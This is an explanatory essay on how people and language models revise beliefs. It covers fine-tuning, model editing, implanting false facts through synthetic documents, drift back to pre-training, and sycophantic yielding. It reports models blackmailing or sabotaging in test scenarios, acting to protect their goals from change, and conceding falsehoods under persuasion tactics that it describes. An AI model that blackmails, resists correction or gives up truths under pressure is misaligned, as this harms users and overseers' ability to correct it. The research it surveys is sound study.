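Most of these experiments measure how much people's beliefs change. Forecasting tournaments also measure accuracy, because each forecast can be checked against what happened. In 2020, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues published an analysis of a four-year tournament in which people made more than 400,000 probability forecasts on nearly 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised their estimates often and by small amounts. Less accurate forecasters tended to repeat their first estimate or to make rare, large changes.

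Small revisions can add up to a large change in belief. If the physician meets four independent reports in favour of D, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, her confidence in her rule should fall from 94% to 89%, then 80%, 67% and 50%. If she dismisses each report because it is too weak to refute the rule by itself, her confidence will still be 94% after the fourth.

People in the tournament who updated often also looked up more information and scored higher on open-mindedness, and those who made small changes had better first estimates, which left them less to correct. Their results therefore don't show that making small changes is enough to make anyone accurate. The training is somewhat better evidence that small changes help, because the organisers assigned it at random. It made people more accurate, and the analysis suggests it did so partly by leading them to revise in smaller steps.

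The forecasters were also estimating the chances of particular events, usually within months, and had seldom based much on their first answer. They received a score when each question closed, whereas a physician who never gives D to older patients gets no such score, however often she revises her estimate.

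## What happens when further training changes an AI model's beliefs or values?

The chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories have something like beliefs, and developers sometimes need to change those beliefs. A language model may give an outdated fact or respond in ways its developers don't want. Developers often correct such problems by fine-tuning, which means training the model further. This raises a version of the physician's problem, because training leaves a model with dispositions to answer in certain ways but no usable record of the text that produced those dispositions.

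### What training leaves behind

A language model predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a program compares the model's prediction of the next word in a passage with the real next word. It then shifts each weight slightly to make the real word more probable:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the error

The slope is how fast the error grows as that weight increases. The program repeats this over trillions of words, so each final weight is its starting value plus the sum of a huge number of small shifts. Many different collections of text could produce the same sum, so it can't be broken back down into its parts, just as a cached value or the physician's odds of 16 to 1 can't.

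Suppose 300 web pages say that drug D harms older patients, and all of them copied the claim from one fabricated trial. Each page shifts the model's weights during training, although together the pages provide no more evidence than the trial. When a journal retracts the trial, nothing in the model links the claim to the trial. Developers could delete the pages and train a new model from scratch, but that costs far too much to do for every retraction.

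Developers who keep the training text can retrain a model without a particular source, but nobody can rerun a physician's education with one trial left out. The comparison with forgetting also fails because the physician once knew why she believed her rule, while a model may never have connected the claim with its source. In that respect, the model is more like Newman's man who calls himself a Tory because he grew up as one.

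Models can also retain some of their training text almost word for word. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, describes how Richard Weiss got Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values. The document was not in the model's instructions, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used it in training. But a model that can recite a document can't necessarily identify which of its answers the document caused.

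Researchers have tried to build a record of sources into language models. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) describes adding an identifier to each pre-training document, then teaching the model to give the identifier of a document that supports its answer. This worked when the researchers also added varied versions of the training text. Such a model could help a developer find which answers a retraction affects. However, the model learns to produce the citation just as it learns to produce the answer, so deleting the document wouldn't change the answer the way it would in a reason maintenance system.

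### Asking a model for its reasons

A model's explanation of its answer can be wrong, as people's explanations were in the choice blindness experiments, where they defended choices they had never made. A researcher can check an explanation by changing the factor it cites. If a model advises against drug D because of the patient's age, the researcher can make the patient younger and see whether the advice changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated experiments of this kind in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They found that tools for reading a model's internal activity didn't help AI agents predict the results any better than reading the conversation did.

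Training can make explanations more accurate. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training that makes a model's stated rules and its behaviour consistent with each other. Before training, one model's explanations were vague and lacked the specifics it gave afterwards. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), researchers trained models to explain their own answers while also teaching them new behaviour on nonsense questions. The models' explanations came to fit the new behaviour rather than the original model's behaviour.

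These methods examine what a model does now and which parts of a question affect its behavior. A physician might use the same approach to learn that she withholds D only from patients over 75, and still not know where she got the rule.

### Do standards of rational belief apply to a model?

Criticising a model as irrational may be a mistake if it has no beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) assume that a model's internal states can represent the world and ask whether any of them are beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas imagining falsely that one is a chef is not. A model that has only been pre-trained has the task of matching its training text. An inaccurate representation of the world would not be defective if it helped the model predict that text, so they conclude that it isn't a belief.

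Fine-tuning can change what a model's internal states are for. Developers often reward models for truthful answers, and Hofweber and colleagues argue that truth then becomes part of those states' purpose. The states can then count as beliefs, and they ought to be consistent because the world, unlike the internet, contains no contradictions.

To apply this to degrees of confidence, they define a model's credence from its replies to the question "Is it the case that...?":

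credence = probability of agreeing ÷ (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

Suppose that when a model is asked whether D harms older patients, it has a 60% chance of agreeing, a 20% chance of disagreeing, and a 20% chance of giving another reply, such as declining to answer. Its credence is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. If its credence in the opposite claim is 40%, the two credences are incoherent because they add up to 115% instead of 100%.

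The argument against such credences is that they are less accurate than they need to be. A common measure of inaccuracy squares the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one) and adds up the results. The model scores 0.223 if D is harmful and 0.923 if it isn't. Credences of 67.5% and 32.5% would score lower in both cases, at 0.211 and 0.911. Anything that aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid the incoherent pair.

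Hofweber and colleagues don't think that Bayes' rule, or any other standard for changing beliefs over time, yet applies to models. They argue that people get evidence by perceiving the world or learning from others, but that it is unclear what would count as evidence for a model. This argument is less persuasive now that models routinely search the web and run their own tests. But they are still right that fine-tuning is a change made to the model, not the model's response to a reason. It resembles Christensen's imaginary device, which replaces its owner's opinion about fish with an expert's. A model's beliefs should still be coherent after fine-tuning.

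### Changing a single fact

Model editing means altering a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular question. A practical question is whether the rest of the model's beliefs adjust to the change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that this is the old, still unsolved problem of belief revision, with some new difficulties added.

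One old difficulty is that a new fact rarely determines what else should change. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau come from the same country, it could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both are something else. AGM uses an ordering of beliefs to make such choices, but nobody has supplied one for a language model.

An edit usually consists of a bare sentence, such as "The Space Needle is in London", without a source or evidence. The physician would give such a claim far more weight if it came from a journal than from a salesman. Developers also want a model to accept their corrections but resist falsehoods from untrustworthy users, and the sentence alone doesn't show which it is. Hase and colleagues also doubt that a few steps of training would cause anything like reasoning. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a fixed body of text, which never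 requires it to revise its beliefs as the world changes.

They tested editing in an artificial world where they could calculate the right answers. They built a set of sentences from about 100,000 facts, in which some facts made others more likely. For example, a person's place of study affected their probable occupation. They trained a small model on these sentences, changed one fact at a time, and compared the results with those of a program that followed Bayes' rule.

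After researchers edited a model's answer to a question, the model always gave the new answer to that question. But when the edit should have changed its answer to another question about the same subject, it gave the correct new answer only 1% of the time. In one case, the researchers edited the model's answer about which university a woman had attended, which should have made her most likely occupation politician instead of Hollywood producer. The model didn't make that inference, and it also didn't accept that the sentence about her new university "is true".

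Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better, since theirs had only 83 million weights and never learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean. Still, the result is a clear example of one belief changing while related beliefs stay the same. A physician whose beliefs changed in this way would say that D is safe but keep prescribing the expensive alternative.

### How deeply does a model hold an implanted belief?

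Fine-tuning on many documents changes a model's beliefs much more effectively than a single edit. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in a model with 70 billion weights, usually one at a time. One was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They compared three methods: stating the falsehood in the model's instructions, editing the weights directly, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if the falsehood were true.

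After training on the documents, the model used the false temperature when it wrote software for a smart oven and when it roughly estimated quantities that depended on it, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Direct editing rarely had such wide effects. Part of this success may be less impressive because the documents were based on a detailed description of a world in which the falsehood was true, including some of its consequences. But with the number of documents held constant, more varied documents also made the model apply the false fact more widely.

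Slocum and colleagues then tried to talk the model out of its new beliefs. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had a second model argue against it for four turns. The model kept most of the implanted beliefs in both tests, although absurd ones, such as a false law of gravity, were more fragile. When challenged, it often abandoned falsehoods that it had only read in its instructions. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training a model to treat facts in its instructions as true. After this training, the model accepted those facts more readily, but it still gave them up more easily under argument than facts it had learned from documents.

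Thinking for longer didn't help either. In tests on another model, it switched answers while reasoning at most about 10% of the time, and for the more plausible falsehoods it usually switched from the true answer to the false one. Slocum and colleagues suggest that developers may not have trained models to question what they already believe.

The model believed the claims almost equally firmly whether they were credited to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. In another test, the researchers began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on belief in the plausible ones. Yet when shown such a document and asked whether it was trustworthy, the model easily identified it as false.

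This looks like the sleeper effect without the delay, since the model absorbed the claim during training as if the warning weren't there. Training the model to pretend that the facts were true, under an instruction that called them false, did work. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer believed the facts. So the way training presents a falsehood can strongly affect whether the model believes it, even if a plain label does not.

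The model also rarely identified the implanted belief when told that it had recently learned something false and asked what it was. It did better when a second model questioned it over several turns, or when it was asked whether it had any surprising beliefs. Asking about surprising beliefs probably worked because the invented documents had often described their claims as surprising, which careful developers could avoid.

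Rebutting evidence is easier to use to correct a model than undercutting evidence. Training on thousands of documents describing D as safe would probably change a model's answers about D, but a notice that its old documents were unreliable might not, even if the notice were attached to them.

### Drifting back towards earlier training

A disposition that developers add late in training can also fade. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "elasticity" for a model's tendency to return to what it learned in pre-training when it is trained further.

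Ji and colleagues measure how well a model fits a body of text by how much the model can compress it. A word takes −log₂(*p*) bits to store if the model gave it probability *p*, so a word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits the text takes. Under certain assumptions about the data, they prove that a little new training worsens the model's fit to each earlier body of text at a rate roughly inversely proportional to that text's size. If the pre-training text is 1,000 times as large as the fine-tuning text, the model's fit to the fine-tuning text should therefore deteriorate about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pre-training text.

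In one set of experiments, a model was fine-tuned in three steps, and a copy was saved after each. Earlier copies were then trained on answers from later ones, and later copies on answers from earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers produced a smaller error in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three sets of data. The difference was sometimes large (0.227 against 0.323) and sometimes trivial (0.1719 against 0.1721). This fits the theory, but the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

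In a second set of experiments, the researchers tested the drift more directly by training models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of desirable text, such as positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the desirable text started out better but lost their good behaviour faster, then levelled off. The early drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pre-training. However, the largest model in the size comparison had only 7 billion weights, and Ji and colleagues did not follow elasticity throughout a model's training.

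The physician's estimate is similarly hard to change when it rests on a long record of patients, and it should be if those patients are good evidence. The large volume of pre-training text also makes what a model learned from it hard to change, but most of that text was never evidence about how an AI system should behave.

Further training can erase an earlier lesson without contradicting it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated material could remove a behaviour that earlier fine-tuning had added, while leaving the model's other abilities intact. The behaviour lasted better when they mixed the harmless material in from the start. In some test scenarios, models have also acted to protect their existing goals or values from change.

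### Teaching reasons along with rules

A model that learns only what to do may not know how to act in a situation its training didn't cover. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. An earlier version was a list of separate principles. Anthropic now gives reasons because it believes models need to "understand why we want them to behave in certain ways", and it expects that understanding to help them use good judgment in new situations.

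In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where an AI could pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail or sabotage. It did so 22% of the time. The researchers suspected that its safety training, mostly ordinary conversations, hadn't covered such situations, so it acted like the AIs described in its pre-training data. It behaved worse when the AI in the story wasn't named Claude, which supports this explanation.

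Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well, even though it was less similar to the test. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvements lasted through later training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

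These effects are large, but the comparisons don't show how much the reasoning contributed, because the examples with reasoning were also better answers in other ways. For the advice examples, having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the constitution more closely mattered most. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The later training also pushed in the same direction as the earlier lessons, so it was an easy test of whether they would last.

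A simpler experiment by de la Fuente and Conmy gives another reason for caution. They trained a small model on mathematics problems with the final answer in a box, then asked it about other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When every training example began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. But an unrelated sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", raised it to 62.5%, and the researchers could not explain why. The sentence about boxing also stated a rule without giving a reason for it.

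In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught three models the same five rules, each in a different version. The first version gave no reason for the rules, the second said the model's constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of them from the fifth, which was to favour America. Later training that rewarded breaking the rules led all three models to break them, and the version they had learned made little difference to their behaviour. But when the researchers asked the models about their choices, those that had learned a reason gave that reason.

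The results may be compatible. Kutasov and colleagues compared reasoning with examples of good behaviour alone, while Khursheed and colleagues stated the rules in every version. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from putting a principle into words, and the justification adds little. But Khursheed and colleagues cite earlier work by Li and others in which explaining the values behind rules made a model less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them. The models Khursheed and colleagues used were also fairly small, and the value they chose, promoting American interests, is an odd foundation for a rule about honesty.

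None of these experiments measured whether a rule depends on its reason, which would matter most to someone who has forgotten the evidence for her principles. Developers could test this by teaching a model two rules, each with its own reason, and then training it on good evidence that one of the reasons is false. If the model gave up that rule and kept the other, its reasons would be serving some of the same purpose as the physician's notes.

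## Do AI models revise their views sensibly when given evidence or arguments?

Unlike fine-tuning, a conversation doesn't change a model's weights, but the model's answers often change when users offer evidence or arguments. Researchers who compared these changes with what the evidence justified found that models changed their answers too little in some experiments and too readily in others.

### What would sensible revision look like?

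Suppose a model is 70% confident that drug D harms older patients. A good trial should change its confidence more than an anecdote does, and evidence against its opinion should count as much as equally strong evidence for it. A user who repeats the anecdote five times or gets annoyed adds no evidence, although a geriatrician's disagreement would be some evidence. If the model comes to think that D is safe, it should also revise related advice, such as a recommendation to use a more expensive drug instead.

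A model's current confidence should also equal the average confidence it expects to have after thinking a question over. If a model at 70% expects to be at 80% afterward, it already has reason to be at 80% and should move there now. It can still expect to change its mind. For example, it might have an even chance of ending at 90% or 50%, which average 70%. Mathematicians call this condition the martingale property, and it should also hold for the physician's evening of reading about D.

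### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test models on questions that they could not answer from memory. They collected a model's belief before and after reasoning on many questions, then fitted a straight line:

change in belief = *M* × starting belief + constant

The slope *M* is the score, and it should be zero. Suppose a model tends to finish at 80% when it starts at 70%, and at 20% when it starts at 30%. Its belief rises 10 points in the first case and falls 10 in the second, so a starting belief 40 points higher goes with a change 20 points higher, and *M* is 0.5. When the score is positive, He and colleagues call it "belief entrenchment", meaning that the model updates towards the opinion it already had. (In AGM, entrenchment instead means how reluctantly a person gives up a belief when some belief has to go.) A negative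 score means that the model tends to retreat from its first opinion.

Some of the questions were forecasts from the prediction sites Metaculus and Polymarket, about events after the models' training data ended. Others were value-laden opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post a view and invite others to change their minds. For the rest, the model had to decide whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The main experiments used GPT-4o, two DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two versions of Llama 4. Each model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself.

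To measure belief, a second model read the reasoning and gave a probability after each step. It was told to give its own view as an independent observer, so the scores partly reflect how convincing the reasoning looked from outside. Two people who did the same task on a small sample mostly agreed with the model (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72).

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and type of question had a positive score.

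| Type of question | Average score per reasoning step | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.037 | 0.026 to 0.048 |
| Paper reviews | 0.086 | 0.074 to 0.098 |
| Value-laden opinions | 0.103 | 0.090 to 0.116 |

These effects are small at each step but can add up. If each step moves a belief a tenth further from 50%, a model that starts at 70% will reach 82% after five steps. At the rate for forecasts, it would reach only 74%.

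Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong made almost no difference. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction, and 0.082 with an instruction to argue only for the existing belief. People in the capital punishment experiment also did no better when told to be objective. Debate reduced entrenchment. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the group built for long reasoning, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others.

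He and colleagues also compared Martingale Scores with accuracy, measured as the squared gap between each forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. For forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a squared gap slightly below 0.25, and a score of about 0.04 to one above 0.25. He and colleagues describe entrenchment as a cause of the errors, but they compared different models and instructions, which may differ in other ways. They did not establish a link between the scores and accuracy for paper reviews, perhaps because acceptance decisions are partly luck.

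A model can get a positive score even when it reasons well. Suppose its first answers are too cautious, so that claims it rates at 70% turn out true 90% of the time. Good reasoning should then raise its confidence, and anyone who knew about its caution could predict the rise. The forecasting results count against this explanation, since the more entrenched models were less accurate. Nobody can run the same check on opinions about values, where the scores were highest.

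### Overreacting to new data

He and colleagues studied models that were thinking without new information. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models new data and found the opposite problem.

Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the best recipe for a chemical reaction, a protein or a similar product. A recipe might include a solvent, a temperature and three other ingredients or conditions. In each of ten rounds, a model proposed a few experiments and received the results from a table of published data. Another model read its reasoning and estimated how likely the first model thought each option was to be in the best recipe.

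The Martingale Scores were negative for every model, so strong opinions tended to weaken sharply when results came in. A second measure compares how much a belief moves with how much its uncertainty falls. For a yes-or-no question, one can measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the belief, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in *p*. A belief that goes from 50% to 90% and back to 50% moves by 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, but its uncertainty ends where it started. The two amounts are equal on average for a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, but the models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell.

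The first results changed the models' beliefs about three times as much as later ones. Some of that may have been justified, because a model that starts out overconfident about chemistry should lower its confidence quickly. But the overreaction continued in every later round. It also appeared when Akke and colleagues replaced the chemicals with unrelated words, such as makes of car and kinds of tree, so that the models had no chemical knowledge to be overconfident about.

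Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the original Martingale Score. If the judge overestimates a model's belief by chance, its next estimate will probably be lower, and the model will seem to have lowered its belief. A simulated perfect reasoner, measured with this kind of error, scored −0.035 instead of zero. The real models still overreacted after a correction for this. The same error would have pushed He and colleagues' scores down, so it can't explain why they were positive.

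Overreaction limited how widely the models explored. They mentioned exploring new possibilities in their reasoning 92% of the time, yet kept proposing experiments close to ones they had already seen. They explored more widely when Akke and colleagues hid the list of past results and let them learn from the data only through a statistical program.

### Do more capable models update better?

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) showed seven open models 100 flips of a coin and asked for the probability of heads after each one. If every possible bias is equally likely at the start, the right answer is the number of heads plus 1, divided by the number of flips plus 2. After six heads in eight flips, that is 7/10. All the models usually moved their estimates in the right direction. The smaller ones, with as few as 3 billion weights, often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger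 ones, with up to 70 billion, often went too far towards 0 or 100%.

That seems to conflict with *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), which reports that larger and more capable models update more coherently. The paper covers five families of models that had received only pre-training, and it measures the correlation between the changes a model made and the changes Bayes' rule required. A correlation ignores scale, so a model whose changes were always twice as large as they should be would still get a perfect result. Larger models may therefore be better at telling strong evidence from weak while still overreacting to both.

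Samanta and colleagues also tested whether a new conclusion affects related ones. Models saw a person's film ratings, worked out which of four viewer types the person belonged to, and predicted the person's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this did not reliably improve their predictions. This is like a physician correctly diagnosing kidney disease but then prescribing the usual dose of a drug that the kidneys clear.

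Longer reasoning helps in several of the newer experiments. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), models' beliefs soon diverged from those of an ideal reasoner who saw the same experiments, and the models succeeded less often as a result. Turning on reasoning narrowed the gap in every case and closed it completely for Gemma-4-31B. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines how models test their own guesses. If the guess is that a hidden rule is "even numbers", a model learns little by trying 2, 4 and 6, and should try an odd number. Recent models with longer reasoning chose more tests that could prove them wrong, and solved more of the problems. *DERELAB* (2026) reports significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task, but extended thinking suppressed it in Qwen3-32B.

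The results from He and colleagues fit this trend better than they first appear to, since most of their models had no special training in long reasoning and the one that did was the least entrenched. But reasoning did not help in the chemistry experiments, where models that reasoned stayed even closer to the data they had seen. The length of an interaction can also matter. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models playing games with hidden information updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires in the early rounds, but less well as the game went on.

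### Giving way under pressure

A user can also push a model to revise its views without supplying any evidence. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested this on five claims: that the Earth is round, that 2 + 2 = 4, that evolution is true, that astronauts landed on the Moon and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They tested eight models in late 2025 and eight successors in February 2026. Every model firmly defended the truth at first but eventually accepted a falsehood or suspended judgment.

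The older models typically gave in within three to eight turns, often after the user appealed to friendship or trust. One DeepSeek model agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be vulnerable and take a risk. Some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals but gave in to the argument that a model only repeats its training data, cannot check it independently, and so should treat all claims as equally uncertain. If that failed, the user accused the model of avoiding the point in a predictable way.

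The argument about training data doesn't undercut the model's grounds for believing the Earth is round. The model would call the Earth flat if nearly all its training text did, but a child would do the same if taught that at school. If the Earth were flat, so much text about a round Earth, including sailors' records and discussions of photographs and time zones, would be extremely unlikely to exist. The text is therefore excellent evidence, even though the model can't go and look.

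The result is less dramatic than it sounds. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way if it did so even once, and they don't report how often it happened. Suspending judgment about the Moon landing is also a smaller error than denying it. Some models may have been playing along, although the researchers excluded answers that openly did so. They also didn't run the same conversations with people, so the experiment can't show that people would have done better.

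Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, compared models with people, again using r/ChangeMyView. They took 3,016 pairs of replies in which one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply. They were right between 54% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both people and models favored long replies and links to sources. People were more open to points that went beyond the original post, whereas models preferred replies that stayed close to it.

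Models can reasonably disagree with Reddit users, who may have been persuaded by a bad argument. It is more troubling that the models' verdicts depended so much on their role. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed to persuade the real one, compared with 17% when it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer. All eight models were more resistant as observers. The two questions are not quite the same, but the difference suggests that models concede more readily when an argument is addressed to them. Samanta and colleagues similarly found that models judging who was at fault in a quarrel favoured the person describing it more when they talked with that person than when they only read the same account.

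### Do these findings conflict?

The same model may cling to its opinions while thinking, overreact to data and give in to pressure. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both stubbornness and oversensitivity in the same models. They asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then told them another model's answer and how accurate that model was. The other model was made up, so the researchers could vary its advice freely.

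Suppose a model is 75% confident in its answer, which is odds of 3 to 1, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds should fall to 3 × 30/70, or about 1.3 to 1, so the model should keep its answer with 56% confidence. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 87.5%. The tested models gave disagreement too much weight compared with agreement, but they also kept their first answer too often when they could see it. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the researchers hid its first answer and in only 13.1% when they left it visible, even though seeing the answer again gave it no new evidence about the city.

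Models may give too much weight to whatever text is in their context, which would explain most of these results. When a model reasons alone, that text is mostly its own initial reasoning. In the chemistry experiments it was the latest data, and in Sokol and colleagues' conversations it was a user's repeated insistence. Akke and colleagues propose this explanation for their own results, calling it "context-stickiness", but extending it to the others is speculative. It doesn't explain why small models reacted too little to coin flips. The experiments also used different models, and some of those that revised their views too little are now old.

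A model's own words don't always make it more extreme. In *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model answered the same multiple-choice question repeatedly. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers, although it had received no new information, and then settled. Further training reduced the drift without making the answers less accurate. So at least some violations of the martingale property are temporary and developers can train them away, although a model can satisfy the property and still be wrong.

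### What the tests show about values

Few of these experiments concern values, and Sokol and colleagues deliberately left out moral claims. In the study by He and colleagues, entrenchment was greatest on value-laden opinions, while Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with people at about the same rate on claims of value, fact and policy.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested values more directly. Pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions, and Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9%. When the other model tried to persuade GPT-5 by giving it information, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. Reading long texts from the opposing political side had weaker effects, changing 27.2% of Grok 4's positions and 13.5% of GPT-5's.

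The debate figures cover more than moral opinions. Half the questions were requests that one model had agreed to answer and another had refused, so a change might just mean that a model had become more or less cautious. More importantly, Geng and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers, but not whether they had been given good reason to. A model that changes half its moral opinions after hearing excellent arguments may be reasoning well.

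A model's stated values may also differ from its choices. Geng and colleagues gave models tasks in which choosing a tool implied taking a side. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choices more often than its stated views (40.0% against 24.9%), whereas GPT-5 changed its stated views more often. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software that differed in four respects, such as safety and effectiveness. A simple formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80.4% of its new ones, but the consideration the model named as most important matched the one the formula identified only 61% of the time. A model that states a new value may therefore go on choosing as before, or its choices may change while its stated values stay the same.

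These experiments also don't measure how long a change lasts. A person who changes her mind about honesty during an argument can keep her new view afterward, but a model usually starts its next conversation with the same weights and no memory of the last one, so it will hold its old value again. The change can last only if the model has a memory that carries over between conversations, or if developers later train it on the conversation.

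### Should a model give up a value it cannot defend?

Sometimes a user makes an argument against one of a model's values that the model can't answer. One reason for the model to change its mind is that values can be wrong. Many people once thought slavery acceptable, and some gave up that view because they couldn't answer the objections. A model that never yields to a moral argument can't correct itself in this way. It may need correction more than people do, because its values come from developers who make mistakes and from whatever its training text happened to contain. If a user shows that two of its principles contradict each other, at least one of them has to change.

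Locke's warning against dropping an opinion just because one can't answer an objection on the spot applies to models too, especially when people are searching for an argument that works. Suppose a model fails to answer 50% of the arguments against a value when the value is wrong, and 5% when it is right. If the model can't answer a single argument picked at random, the likelihood ratio is 10, which is considerable evidence that the value is wrong. But suppose a persuader tries 100 independent arguments on copies of the model and uses whichever one works. Even if the value is right, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The likelihood ratio is then almost exactly 1, so the model's failure to answer is almost no evidence that the value is wrong.

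The model has no record of the 99 failed attempts, since each took place in a separate conversation. People seldom face this problem on such a scale. A salesman can't rehearse on a hundred copies of the physician, and persuading her changes only one doctor's mind, whereas an argument that persuades one copy of a model will probably persuade the others.

A model can also reject a conclusion without refuting the argument for it, by saying that it sees no flaw in the argument but is more confident that the conclusion is false than that every premise is true. This is the right response to a clever proof that 2 + 2 = 5. Sokol and colleagues expect it of anyone with core beliefs, and point out that no model responded this way when it gave in. Their observation is true by definition, since a model that responded this way would not have given in.

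The response is harder to justify for values. Arithmetic has enormous independent support, whereas a model's confidence in a moral principle may come only from its training. The model has more reason to keep the principle if it also fits firm judgments about many particular cases and people with quite different starting points accept it. "Don't torture people for fun" easily meets both conditions, but "Never help anyone break a contract" doesn't, so a good argument against it should lower the model's confidence somewhat.

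### Open discussion and stable conduct

A model may be able to change its opinions in response to arguments without immediately changing its behaviour. Suppose a model has a rule against revealing medical records, and a user argues that his case is an exception. If wrongly revealing a record does 20 times as much harm as wrongly withholding it, the model should break the rule only when it is more than about 95% confident that the user is right. An argument could raise its confidence from 1% to 40%, which is a large change of opinion, without changing what it should do. The threshold would be lower if withholding the record could lead to someone's death.

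A physician who thinks a hospital safety protocol is mistaken can argue against it in meetings while following it on the ward until the committee changes it. Her colleagues can rely on her in the meantime, and the people who consider her argument are not under pressure from a patient in front of them. Anthropic takes a similar approach in its constitution for Claude. It wants Claude to be free to reach unconventional conclusions when discussing ethics, but to keep a strong default towards behaving conventionally. If someone argues for breaking one of a few absolute prohibitions, such as the one on helping to create biological weapons, Claude can admit that the argument is interesting and plausible and still refuse.

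The physician's view of the protocol is sincere even though she waits for the committee before acting on it. Critics could fairly say that a moral opinion is hardly an opinion if it is permanently kept from influencing conduct, but her wait is temporary. In practice, models may not be able to keep opinion and conduct apart. Claude Sonnet 4's choices changed more than its stated views did, which is the reverse of what this policy requires. The newer models in Sokol and colleagues' experiment first conceded abstract points about knowledge, then applied them to particular facts, and finally gave up the facts. For a model that behaves like this, an honest concession early in a conversation can be the first step towards doing what the user wanted.

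Stable conduct also protects bad values. A model trained to put American interests first, like those in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, would keep doing so however strong the objections were. The policy therefore works only if someone who can change the model hears about the arguments it loses and takes them seriously. A company may be slow to do that when the value is profitable. But a model that can admit it has no answer at least leaves a record of the problem, whereas one trained to defend all its values will justify the bad ones too.
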